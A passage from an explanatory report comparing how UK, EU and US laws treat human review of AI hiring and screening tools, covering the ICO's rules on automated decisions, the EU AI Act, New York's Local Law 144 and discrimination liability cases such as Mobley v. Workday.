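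This manager is better placed than many recruiters because she has access to the answers, the power to choose anyone and some training. She fails the test because she doesn't use them for the red applicants, so an employer can't satisfy it just by giving her permissions and a written policy. The case study does not classify the rejections of amber applicants whose applications she never opens, but if spot checks are not enough, those rejections must be solely automated too.

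In the contrasting example, which the ICO accepts as meaningful human involvement, a tool analyses applicants' interview answers and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, weighs up the tool's recommendations, and can also consult other information such as CVs. She then decides whether each applicant goes forward.

The regulator does not say how many applicants the recruiter in its example has. With 1,000, the work would take her 50 hours at the pace assumed earlier. The example also does not show that her final choices are good, since a recruiter could meet the legal test and still be as mistaken as the tool. In the first French experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, people could read both CVs and still tended to follow the software's wrong advice.

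The law can therefore treat applicants for the same job differently. The recruiter weighs the answers of those near the top, while the tool in effect rejects those near the bottom. The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that some of their decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards.

Employers may not welcome either option, but the ICO is not asking them to stop using the tools. It says automation can process many applications quickly and consistently, and it expects vendors to review how they design and market their tools. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals automated rejections entirely. Those employers may find the second option easier to accept, since they don't claim that a person decides.

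### Does configuring the tool count?

The ICO does not accept that people were involved in every rejection just because they chose the criteria, the weights and the cut-off. It accepts that managers and psychologists help to configure the models behind fit scores, but says they do this long before any decision about a real person, so it cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome.

The reason about timing is only partly convincing. On the day of the decision, a recruiter who has seen all the scores can raise the cut-off from 60 to 75, which removes everyone who scored between 60 and 74. Choosing the weights months earlier also affects who gets through, as the example of Applicants A and B showed.

 

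A better reason for the same conclusion also limits the "I set the criteria" defence. Whoever sets the weights has chosen a policy for all applicants without considering any one of them. Article 22 and its UK successors protect people from being rejected without individual consideration, no matter when the weights were set.

Employers can fairly object that the law treats similar applicants differently. If a clerk scored paper applications with a points table and rejected everyone under 75, nobody would call the result a solely automated decision. Yet an applicant with an unusual career would do no better than with software, unless the clerk happened to notice something odd and mention it to someone. Because the law regulates automated processing, only the applicant screened by software gets its safeguards. That may be a reason to protect the clerk's applicants better, but it doesn't show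 that configuring software amounts to considering an application.

### Does a knockout question make a decision?

The ICO treats knockout questions differently and does not regard their results as decisions. Its draft compares this sort of rule to a business's advance decision about which payment cards to accept. The system accepts or rejects each card, but a human has already made the decision.

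This is hard to reconcile with its position on configuring a tool. The person who sets a knockout question is credited with every rejection that follows, while the person who sets the weights for a fit score is treated as uninvolved, even though both did their work before anyone applied.

The two positions can be reconciled if the test is whether the software makes a judgement of its own. On this view, when an applicant answers "no" to the question about the right to work, a person has made the whole decision, because the software has nothing to assess. But if the software rates her adaptability from a written answer, it is making a judgement and so decides part of the case.

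The distinction works well for a yes-or-no question about something the employer can't waive, but it is less clear for other fixed rules. In its older draft on recruitment, the ICO describes a multiple-choice aptitude test that software marks by counting correct answers. The ICO says that eliminating half the applicants on their scores, without anyone considering their overall performance, is a solely automated decision. But counting correct answers and applying a cut-off is also a fixed rule. The ICO could reply that a test evaluates the applicant and a question about work permits does not, but it has not said exactly where evaluation begins.

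A knockout question can easily turn into an assessment, as the programming question that Privacy International set on Talenteria shows. The software had to interpret the applicant's answer, so it probably made a decision as the ICO uses the term, even though an employer might think of the question as a simple filter.

Employers also have an incentive to rewrite their criteria as yes-or-no questions. An employer who asks "Do you have five years' experience of managing a team?" and rejects everyone who answers "no" may avoid the safeguards, though a person reading the CV might have accepted four years and a good reference. The regulator's examples of knockout questions include skills that the employer considers a requirement, so its position covers more than legal obstacles to hiring. Applicants who misunderstand the question are particularly vulnerable, because these rules don't require anyone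 to let them correct their answers.

### What a rejected applicant can ask for

When an employer in the UK makes a solely automated decision about an applicant, Article 22C requires it to give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, an employer must explain how and why it reached the decision in her case, and can't just repeat the general description in its privacy notice. It should also say which factors contributed and whether it used profiling. To do this, the employer has to understand the rules or factors behind the tool's output. Neither of the platforms that Privacy International tested explained how it calculated a score from a CV, so an employer that relied on one of them might be unable to comply.

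Making representations means giving the employer the applicant's point of view, including information the employer may have missed. For example, she could point out that her CV lists a qualification under its foreign name.

Human involvement happens before a decision and determines whether it was solely automated, whereas human intervention happens afterwards, when the applicant asks a person to review the decision. The reviewer needs access to the original data, must consider anything the applicant adds, and must be able to change the result. An employer cannot substitute its own spot checks for this review, because the applicant must be able to start it.

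She may use all these rights in a single email saying the decision is wrong and asking someone to look again. The employer must respond without undue delay and within a month, or up to three months if the request is complex. That may be too slow to help her, since the employer could fill the job in the meantime. The older ICO draft on recruitment says employers must correct errors quickly enough to avoid unfairly eliminating the applicant. In many cases that will mean correcting them within days.

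For the employer with 940 rejected applicants, this route takes much less work than reading every application. Suppose 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes 15 minutes. The employer would do 47 reviews in just under 12 hours, compared with 47 hours to read all 940 applications. It saves this time because the other 893 people don't ask. Some of them will have accepted the result, but others may be good applicants who assumed they weren't, or who had already moved on to the next application.

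The older ICO draft gives an example of this trade-off. An employer receives 20,000 applications for graduate jobs and uses software that is 99.9% accurate to eliminate people who don't meet the minimum criteria. The regulator calculates that the software is likely to eliminate 20 suitable people. This assumes that every error is a wrongful rejection, so the number will be lower if the software also lets through some unsuitable people. The employer tells applicants that the software removes only those who don't meet the criteria, so anyone rejected despite meeting them knows to complain.

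Such complaints work well when the criteria are clear, because an applicant with the required degree knows she has it. If the software rejected her for scoring 58 on "fit", she has no similar way to know it made a mistake and has to rely on the employer's explanation. Most of the tools in the earlier experiments were also far less accurate than 99.9%.

Employers rarely hear from rejected applicants, but they can learn something about them from challenges. The ICO advises employers to monitor the results, because if reviewers regularly change challenged decisions, the system may have a fault. The people who complain aren't a representative sample, so an employer can't use their cases to calculate the tool's error rate. But if reviewers reinstate 10 of the 47, the employer has good reason to look at the others.

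Few of the employers in the ICO's study had these safeguards ready, because they did not think they were making solely automated decisions. The ICO found that many could adapt their ordinary procedures for contesting recruitment decisions and getting a person to intervene, but they usually did not tell applicants that a tool had made the decision.

### Are the UK rules final?

Articles 22A to 22D are law, but in November 2026 the ICO had still not settled its detailed interpretation of them. It consulted on *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) from 31 March to 29 May and, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, had indicated that the final version would follow in the summer. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still referred to its "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products". The ICO has also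 been reviewing its separate draft on recruitment, which predates the new articles.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, so it will carry more weight than the guidance. The position on knockout questions could still change before the code takes effect.

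The regulator is also collecting evidence about AI agents for the code. The themes include security, record-keeping and who counts as controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers may matter to recruiters whose agents approve some candidates by themselves.

In the EU, the original Article 22 still applies alongside the AI Act's separate human oversight rules. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. Authorities that choose to take part will look at screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and applicants' access to information about them.

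## What do laws on AI hiring tools require of the human reviewer?

Under data protection law, an employer has fewer duties to a rejected applicant if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Not all laws on AI hiring tools work this way. In New York City, the local law does not apply if recruiters give enough weight to factors other than the tool's score. The EU's AI Act applies however much discretion the recruiter has, and it requires the employer to appoint someone competent to oversee the tool. In Illinois, an employer that uses AI in hiring must tell people so, even if a recruiter reviews the tool's output.

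### Why a reviewer does not take a tool outside the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to what they are for. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment or selection, including targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Employers may use a high-risk tool, but both they and the vendor must meet certain conditions. In the act's terms, the vendor is usually the tool's "provider" and the employer its "deployer".

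According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a tool's intended purpose determines whether it falls within Annex III. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so it does not change the classification. The Commission adds that a vendor cannot get a tool exempted simply by requiring a person to be involved in its use.

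The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of examples from the draft, describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". Although recruiters can review, override or add to its recommendations, the Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. Most of the CV-matching software described earlier closely fits this example.

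Under the draft, a tool is covered if it appreciably influences the hiring process, for example by giving some applicants priority, even if it does not decide who gets the job. That would probably include a tool whose advice recruiters often ignore, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, with limited exceptions. The Commission points out that safeguards added by the vendor or user do not make a banned tool lawful, so human review is not enough.

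The guidelines are not final. The Commission consulted on them until 23 July 2026 and, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow them.

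Classifying tools by intended purpose works less well for general chatbots, because the vendor defines the purpose and may not list recruitment. Under Article 25 of the act, anyone who changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer whose recruiters paste CVs into ChatGPT and ask for a percentage match might therefore be responsible for the design of a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

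### Preparatory tasks and profiling

A vendor may also claim an exemption. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the article on classification, a tool in a high-risk area is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
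- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under the last condition, as the Commission's draft explains it, a preparatory task comes before the assessment and adds only structure or general information. Examples are converting CVs to a single file format and sorting degrees into standard categories without judging them. A tool that evaluates a particular applicant, or recommends what to do with her, goes beyond preparation, even if its vendor describes it as decision support.

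Even if a vendor persuaded a regulator that its scores were preparatory, the tool would still be high-risk if it profiled people, because profiling rules out the exemption whichever condition the tool meets. The act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the Commission divides it into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone. A fit score has all three, because software calculates it from the applicant's CV to judge how well she would do the job.

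The exemption therefore mostly covers administrative tools. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews, sends acknowledgement emails or organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The draft is slightly inconsistent about the database, which it describes as a narrow procedural task while citing the clause on preparatory tasks.

Another example is a tool that checks whether an applicant is on the official register of lawyers. It returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem themselves. The check is similar to a knockout question, but the Commission says the tool does not filter candidates. A version that automatically rejected everyone it could not confirm might lose the exemption, even though the UK's ICO does not regard the result of a fixed knockout rule as a decision.

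Vendors cannot avoid the act by dividing a product into harmless parts. Software that only extracts job titles and dates from CVs might be exempt on its own, but if a ranking tool uses what it extracts, the Commission assesses them as one system. This makes sense, because an applicant will rank lower if the extraction software misses two of their jobs. The Commission takes the same approach to AI agents that work together.

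The draft also covers some uses of AI before anyone applies. A tool is exempt if it only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description, but not if it determines which qualifications are necessary. The Commission recognizes that a chatbot's list of requirements can affect who succeeds, even though a recruiter who accepts the list may think of it as help with drafting.

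A tool that employers use to supervise their recruiters could count as high-risk. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from past hiring decisions before a vacancy is filled and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The third condition might have exempted this tool, but the Commission says it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A tool that reviews anonymised records of completed decisions can qualify for the exemption.

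Vendors make the first judgement about whether their tools are exempt. A vendor that considers its tool exempt must document why before selling it, show the assessment to the authorities on request, and register the tool. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that the 2026 amendments reduced the registration requirements. An employer buying a tool that its vendor considers exempt would be sensible to ask for the assessment too.

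### What the vendor has to make possible

Under Article 14, the vendor must design a high-risk tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the tool must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
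- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the tool in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The vendor can build in measures that make this possible, specify measures for the employer to take, or do both. Much of the list resembles the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs.

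Some of the commercial tools discussed earlier might not easily meet these requirements. A recruiter cannot easily interpret a score correctly if nobody explains how the software calculated it, as on the platforms that Privacy International tested. It may matter less if the recruiter cannot change the score, because they can still disregard it. A way to stop the tool matters most when it sends rejections by itself.

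Automation bias is the only psychological bias that Article 14 mentions. The vendor has to enable overseers to remain aware of it, but does not have to show that they resist it. A warning above the list of applicants might satisfy a lenient regulator. However, the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which included a warning, gives little reason to think that one is enough to counter the bias.

A vendor controls what the recruiter sees first and whether rejected applicants are one click away or hidden behind a filter, though it cannot control how the recruiter thinks. Regulators could sensibly judge vendors on these design choices, but they have no settled test to apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias and understands the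 tool's limits well enough.

Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. There is no equivalent rule for hiring, and Article 14 does not require anyone to read a rejected applicant's CV.

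### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments kept this wording.

The article does not define "support", but support ought to include time. A recruiter may have years of experience, a certificate in using the software and permission to reverse any score. But if her manager gives her three hours to deal with 1,000 applications, she can use that permission for only a few of them.

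Employers may find it easier to document who is assigned to oversee an AI hiring tool than to document the oversight itself. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for overseeing the tool, but not whether that person understands how the tool works or has ever disagreed with its output.

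An employer has other duties that do not depend on how well the recruiter reviews the shortlist. It must:

- follow the vendor's instructions;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, and suspend its use and report the matter if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
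- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk tool on them.

The duty to tell applicants covers tools that help make decisions as well as tools that make them, so it applies even when a recruiter decides. An employer must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk tool at the workplace.

Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of the tool's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right applies when the employer based the decision on the tool's output, even if the decision was not solely automated. This could help an applicant who cannot get an explanation under the GDPR because the employer says that a recruiter rejected her.

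None of these duties requires anyone to review every application. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants appoints a trained analyst to oversee its screening tool. She compares scores across groups of applicants, reads a sample of the rejected applications, reverses the mistakes she finds and can switch the tool off. That might well satisfy Article 26, even though nobody has opened most of the 940 rejected applications. Under the GDPR, most of those rejections would probably still be solely automated decisions.

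A recruiter who reads all 1,000 applications and forms her own view of each may keep the employer outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but the employer must still keep logs, monitor the tool and inform applicants under the AI Act. The two laws overlap, but an employer that complies with one may not comply with the other.

### When the EU duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, days before the deadline. The duties for recruitment tools now apply from 2 December 2027.

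Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and some countries were slow to set up their authorities. Legislators chose a fixed date that does not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

The act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore launch a screening tool in November 2027 and keep supplying that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

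Vendors often change their software, and Talenteria says it has changed its own since Privacy International's tests. If authorities treat a new language model or new scoring criteria as a significant change in design, few tools will remain exempt for long. Otherwise, an applicant in 2029 may have fewer protections because the employer uses an older product.

### How an employer can classify itself out in New York City

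New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

A tool falls under the law only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. On an ordinary reading, that would cover most tools that rank applicants for a recruiter. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a narrower definition in its implementing rule. An employer meets the test only if it does one of these things:

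- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer might choose whom to interview using a fit score, a recruiter's reading of the CV and a short phone call. The law applies if the score counts for 40% of the decision and the other two count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, because the score then has no more weight than the others. The employer can therefore remove the duty to audit the tool by changing the weights in a policy document, and the same people may still get interviews.

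Many recruiters don't use numerical weights. They look at the score and the CV and form an impression, and an employer can sincerely believe that the score was a minor factor. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed that self-reports are not reliable evidence of how much the score mattered.

The recruiter with 1,000 applicants rejected 940 of them based only on their scores. On a plain reading of the rule, her employer relied solely on the tool for those rejections and needs an audit. The employer could wrongly conclude that the law does not apply, because she weighs several things when she chooses 12 people from the 60 on the shortlist.

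The city had a reason to limit the law's scope. Audits cost money, and covering every minor use of software would burden employers without helping applicants much. But whether the law covers a tool depends on how recruiters use it, which outsiders cannot see. The law also sets no standard for the recruiter whose judgement exempts a tool, so she need not have any training or know how the score works.

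For the tools that are covered, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that selects applicants, the calculation is:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If the tool selects 6% of women and 8% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although a low one may support a discrimination claim. The audit measures the tool's results, not the recruiter's, so it cannot show whether she corrected a bias or added one.

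### What happened when people checked

Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 bias audits, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that their tools did not "substantially assist or replace" anyone's judgement. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Employers do not have to publish their reasons for thinking the law doesn't apply.

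The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. Nobody has tested these in a hearing.

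The Comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, explains part of the gap. The department had trouble identifying breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. Such applicants are unlikely to complain, so an employer that ignores the law completely may be harder to catch than one that posts a poor audit.

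Enforcement may improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections would help find employers that plainly rely on a score and have no audit. They would help less with an employer whose written policy gives the score a third of the weight, because the rule allows that.

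### California's two sets of rules

California regulates AI hiring tools through privacy law, where a recruiter's review matters a great deal, and through civil rights law, where it matters very little.

The state's privacy regulations, finalised in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations then define human involvement. The reviewer must:

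- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information that is relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employer whose recruiter does all this is not using "automated decisionmaking technology" as the regulations define it, so the duties attached to that technology do not apply. A reviewer can also remove a duty in New York City, but the rule there concerns how much the score counts. California requires the reviewer to know what she is doing and to look at more than the score. A recruiter who rejects 940 people without opening their applications has not analysed the other relevant information about them. Those rejections do not meet California's standard for human review, however carefully she reads the other 60 files.

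The Californian definition resembles the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement and has some of the same weaknesses. It sets no minimum time per application. An employer would also find it easier to prove that the reviewer had authority than that she did any analysis, unless it kept a record of what she looked at.

If the regulations do apply, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and explain on request how it worked in their case. It must generally also let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Another exception covers a hiring tool that the employer uses only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided that the tool works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many screening tools could qualify for this second exception, so Californian applicants may get a notice and an explanation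 more often than a right to opt out. As adopted, these duties apply from 1 January 2027. Most small firms are exempt because the underlying privacy act does not cover them.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, define an automated decision system to include a computational process that "facilitates" human decision-making about employment, so adding a recruiter does not exempt a screening tool. The regulations confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination applies when an employer uses such a system, and they require employers to keep related records for four years. Evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias, or failed to, can matter in a claim.

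These regulations set no qualifications for the reviewer, which is understandable because discrimination law mainly concerns the result. Appointing an excellent reviewer doesn't guarantee that an employer won't discriminate, and an employer can treat everyone lawfully without one.

### Illinois and Colorado

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if this has the effect of discriminating against people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Employers also must not use postcodes as a proxy for those characteristics, and they must give notice that they use AI for these purposes. These duties apply to the use of AI in general, so they still apply when a person reviews the AI's output. Human review may make a discriminatory result less likely, but it does not excuse the employer if one occurs.

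An older Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their recorded interviews, and to explain how the AI works. Since 2022, an employer that relies solely on the AI's analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview has also had to collect and report data on applicants' race and ethnicity. Employers can easily avoid this reporting duty by having a recruiter watch the videos too. They can then say that they did not rely solely on the AI, and the state gets no data that might reveal a bias.

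Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI act in 2024. In 2025 it failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026. The following describes the 2024 text, which may have been amended since, so employers would need to check whether it is still the law in force.

The act covers AI systems that make certain important decisions, including employment decisions, or are a "substantial factor" in them. To be a substantial factor, a system's output must help make the decision and be able to change the result. This test is much easier to meet than New York City's, because a score can change a result without outweighing everything else. A fit score on a recruiter's screen would normally count.

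Under the 2024 text, the human reviewer's main role comes after the decision. An employer that rejects an applicant with the help of a high-risk system must tell the applicant the main reasons, let them correct inaccurate personal data, and offer an appeal. The appeal must include human review if that is technically feasible, and the employer cannot substitute an earlier look at the shortlist. As with the UK's right to human intervention, however, only applicants who ask for a review benefit from it.

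### The laws compared

The table gives the main rule under each law. The dates show when the duties for hiring tools start, and the Colorado entry refers to the 2024 text.

| Law | What triggers it | Effect of adding a reviewer | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A tool intended for recruitment or selection, unless exempt | Satisfies part of the oversight duty if she is competent and supported; other duties remain | 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
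| New York City Local Law 144 | Output that "substantially" assists or replaces discretion | Can remove the duties if the score does not outweigh every other factor or overrule her | July 2023 | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| California privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | Removes the duties if she understands the output, analyses the relevant information and has authority | 1 January 2027 | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |
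| California civil rights regulations | A system that makes or facilitates an employment decision | Leaves the duties unchanged | 1 October 2025 | Civil Rights Department; applicants can also sue |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Use of AI in recruitment or hiring | Leaves the duties unchanged | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights |
| Illinois video interview law (reporting duty) | Sole reliance on AI analysis to choose people for interview in person | Removes the duty to report | 2022 | Reports go to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity |
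| Colorado AI act | AI that is a substantial factor in an employment decision | Leaves the duties unchanged before the decision; satisfies the duty to offer an appeal after it | 30 June 2026, as postponed in 2025 | Attorney general |

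## Who is liable when a shortlist discriminates or is wrong?

An employer that carries out every oversight duty in the AI Act can still owe an applicant compensation for discrimination. But it may owe nothing to an excellent applicant it rejected because its software misread her CV. Private employers in the US, the UK and the EU generally have no legal duty to hire the best applicant, or even to interview her. If a screening tool drops every tenth CV at random, the rejected applicants have no discrimination claim because the fault affects every group alike.

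Rejected applicants may also have claims outside discrimination law. European and UK data protection law requires employers to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a violation. Some American applicants are trying to use the law on consumer reports. But most of the law on unfair shortlists is discrimination law, and disparate impact is the part that best fits a screening tool.

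### How disparate impact works

Under US law, an employer commits disparate treatment when it intentionally treats someone worse because of her race, sex or age. Disparate impact is unlawful discrimination that doesn't require intent. It occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. British and EU lawyers call a similar wrong indirect discrimination.

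Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example are 600 men and 400 women, and the tool's shortlist of 60 contains 48 men and 12 women.

- Selection rate for men: 48 ÷ 600 = 8%
- Selection rate for women: 12 ÷ 400 = 3%
- Impact ratio: 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375

Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. If the tool had no tendency to favour men, a gap this large would occur about one time in 1,000. The same ratio in a much smaller pool could easily be due to chance.

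An applicant does not win on the figures alone, because the employer can defend the practice under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin. To do so, the employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have served the employer as well and that the employer refused to adopt it.

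If the tool shortlists few women because it marks down career breaks, the employer would have to show that people with career breaks do this job worse. Showing that the tool learned the pattern from past hires would not be enough, because those hires may only reflect the tastes of past managers. Under the federal law on age discrimination, employers have a lighter burden and need only prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In the UK, the employer must show that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and the EU's test is similar.

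### Why a balanced final list is not a defence

Suppose the recruiter reads the 60 shortlisted applications and invites seven men and five women to interview. That is 1.17% of the men who applied and 1.25% of the women. The employer might argue that a process with this result cannot have discriminated against women.

The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test before it considered anything else. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of the 259 white candidates. Choosing only from those who had passed, the state promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued.

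The court held, by five votes to four, that the favourable "bottom line" was no defence. Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so the state could not make up for excluding some Black candidates by promoting others. The dissenting judges reasonably objected that it was inconsistent to let the employees use group figures to bring their claim but not let the state use group figures to answer it. The majority replied that the pass rates were evidence of a barrier, and that promoting other people did not remove the barrier for those who had failed.

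The same reasoning applies to the 388 women the tool left off the shortlist. At the men's selection rate, 32 women would have reached the recruiter instead of 12. She may have chosen fairly among the 60 applicants on the shortlist, but that could not help anyone the tool had already excluded.

Human review matters more if the recruiter really considers all 1,000 applications and treats the score as one factor among several. The score is then not a barrier like the one in *Teal*, and an applicant will find it harder to isolate its effect. But Congress provided in 1991 that a court may treat a whole selection process as a single practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The employer might then have to justify the combination of tool and recruiter.

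The recruiter also cannot safely correct the imbalance by favouring women at the end, because choosing people by sex is disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had passed, because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. It is safer for an employer that finds a problem to fix the tool before the next vacancy.

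### The employer

The employer is the most obvious defendant, because it offers the job and chose the tool. A federal judge in California confirmed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) that an employer cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to another company. Its usual defences are that the tool measured something the job requires, that a recruiter made the decision, or that the tool played no part in the applicant's rejection. The recruiter's involvement is a weak defence to a disparate impact claim if the tool controlled which applicants she saw.

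In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 covers the arrangements an employer makes for deciding whom to hire, which would include a screening tool. It also makes the employer liable for discrimination by employees in the course of their work, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. That defence suits a case where a recruiter ignored her training, but is a poor fit when the employer itself chose the discriminatory tool. EU directives on race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics impose comparable duties through each country's law.

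The best-known American settlement involved a much cruder tool than a fit score. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the US to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant found out when she applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 but denied wrongdoing.

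In this case, often described as the first settlement over AI hiring bias, the EEOC alleged disparate treatment through a fixed age limit. No court ruled on the facts. The case confirms that employers are responsible for rules they put into software, but it gives little guidance on tools whose effects nobody intended.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Mobley's case against Workday is the main test of whether a vendor is liable too. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, that he met the requirements, and that employers rejected him every time.

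Workday first argued that discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. Lin had dismissed Mobley's original complaint but allowed him to try again. In July 2024 she accepted one of his new theories, that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and courts elsewhere had applied this to outside companies that took over functions such as hiring or administering benefits.

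The theory depends on what the employer has delegated. Lin compared Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. On that account, it made no difference that software did the work rather than a person reading CVs.

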